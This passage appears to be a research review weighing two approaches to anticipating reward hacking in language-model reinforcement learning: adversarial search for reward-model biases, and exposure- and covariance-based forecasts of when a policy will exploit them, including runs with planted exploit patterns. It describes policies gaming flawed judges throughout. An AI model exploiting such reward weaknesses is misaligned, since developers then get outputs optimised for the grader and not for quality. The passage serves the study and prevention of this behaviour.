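Adversarial search found that some reward models gave high scores to unpunctuated text and repeated prompts, but overtrained policies wrote neither. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy accept that a policy may never learn some of the biases their search found, because the text that triggers them is too different from anything it would write. They think these biases are still worth knowing about, since it is hard to predict whether or when they will appear during training. Lyu and colleagues argue that the risk depends on the policy and the judge together, and that a developer can measure it beforehand.

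The evidence on the first exploit favours Lyu and colleagues. Their 14 patterns are the kind of weakness at issue, since earlier researchers had found them by probing judges. Only 19 of 174,760 responses from the unmodified policy matched any pattern, and three control runs without planting showed no exploitation. In their data, the number of steps before the first exploit was roughly 280 divided by the exposure. At the natural rate, the exposure would be below 0.03 even if the judge accepted every matching response, which puts the first exploit near step 10,000. That extrapolates far beyond runs of 300 steps, but it shows why a judge can have a glaring fault that a short run never exploits.

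However, the base rate for a given weakness can vary. In CHERRL, the same model with the same bonus exploited the fixed structure on one set of prompts and not on the other. Lyu and colleagues cite a finding that exploits in about 1% of fine-tuning examples are enough to make the behaviour return in reinforcement learning, and their own six runs with two planted patterns used only 3% to 3.8%. They also cite an earlier study in which a policy did exploit one of their judges, presumably without anyone planting the pattern first. A policy that can't find a weakness today may find it after a change in training data, prompts or run length.

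The results after the first exploit support the searchers. In the runs with two planted patterns, the patterns that took over later had exposures of 0.89 to 1.46, while the lowest exposure of any exploited pattern in the main experiment was 1.92. Blocking the winning pattern delayed the first exploit by only 10 and 20 steps before another pattern replaced it. The quality forecasts that reversed within 200 steps and the covariances that changed sign also support the searchers.

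Forecasts can also miss patterns. Exposure can be calculated only for patterns already on a list, which a search can supply. The covariance method needs no list, but it detects only features that appear in the samples. A feature with a base rate of one in 10,000 has about a 27% chance of appearing at least once in 3,200 responses. If it doesn't appear, its sample covariance is zero, and the method forecasts no growth, however large the feature's reward bonus is.

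A developer can combine the two approaches by searching for weaknesses, then measuring repeatedly during training how often they appear in the current policy's responses. For Lyu and colleagues, 4,000 samples, about 5% of the responses in one training run, were enough to find every pattern that could win. In the three runs with a takeover, the second pattern emerged 10, 20 and 130 steps after the first, so a check every 100 steps would have come too late for two of them.
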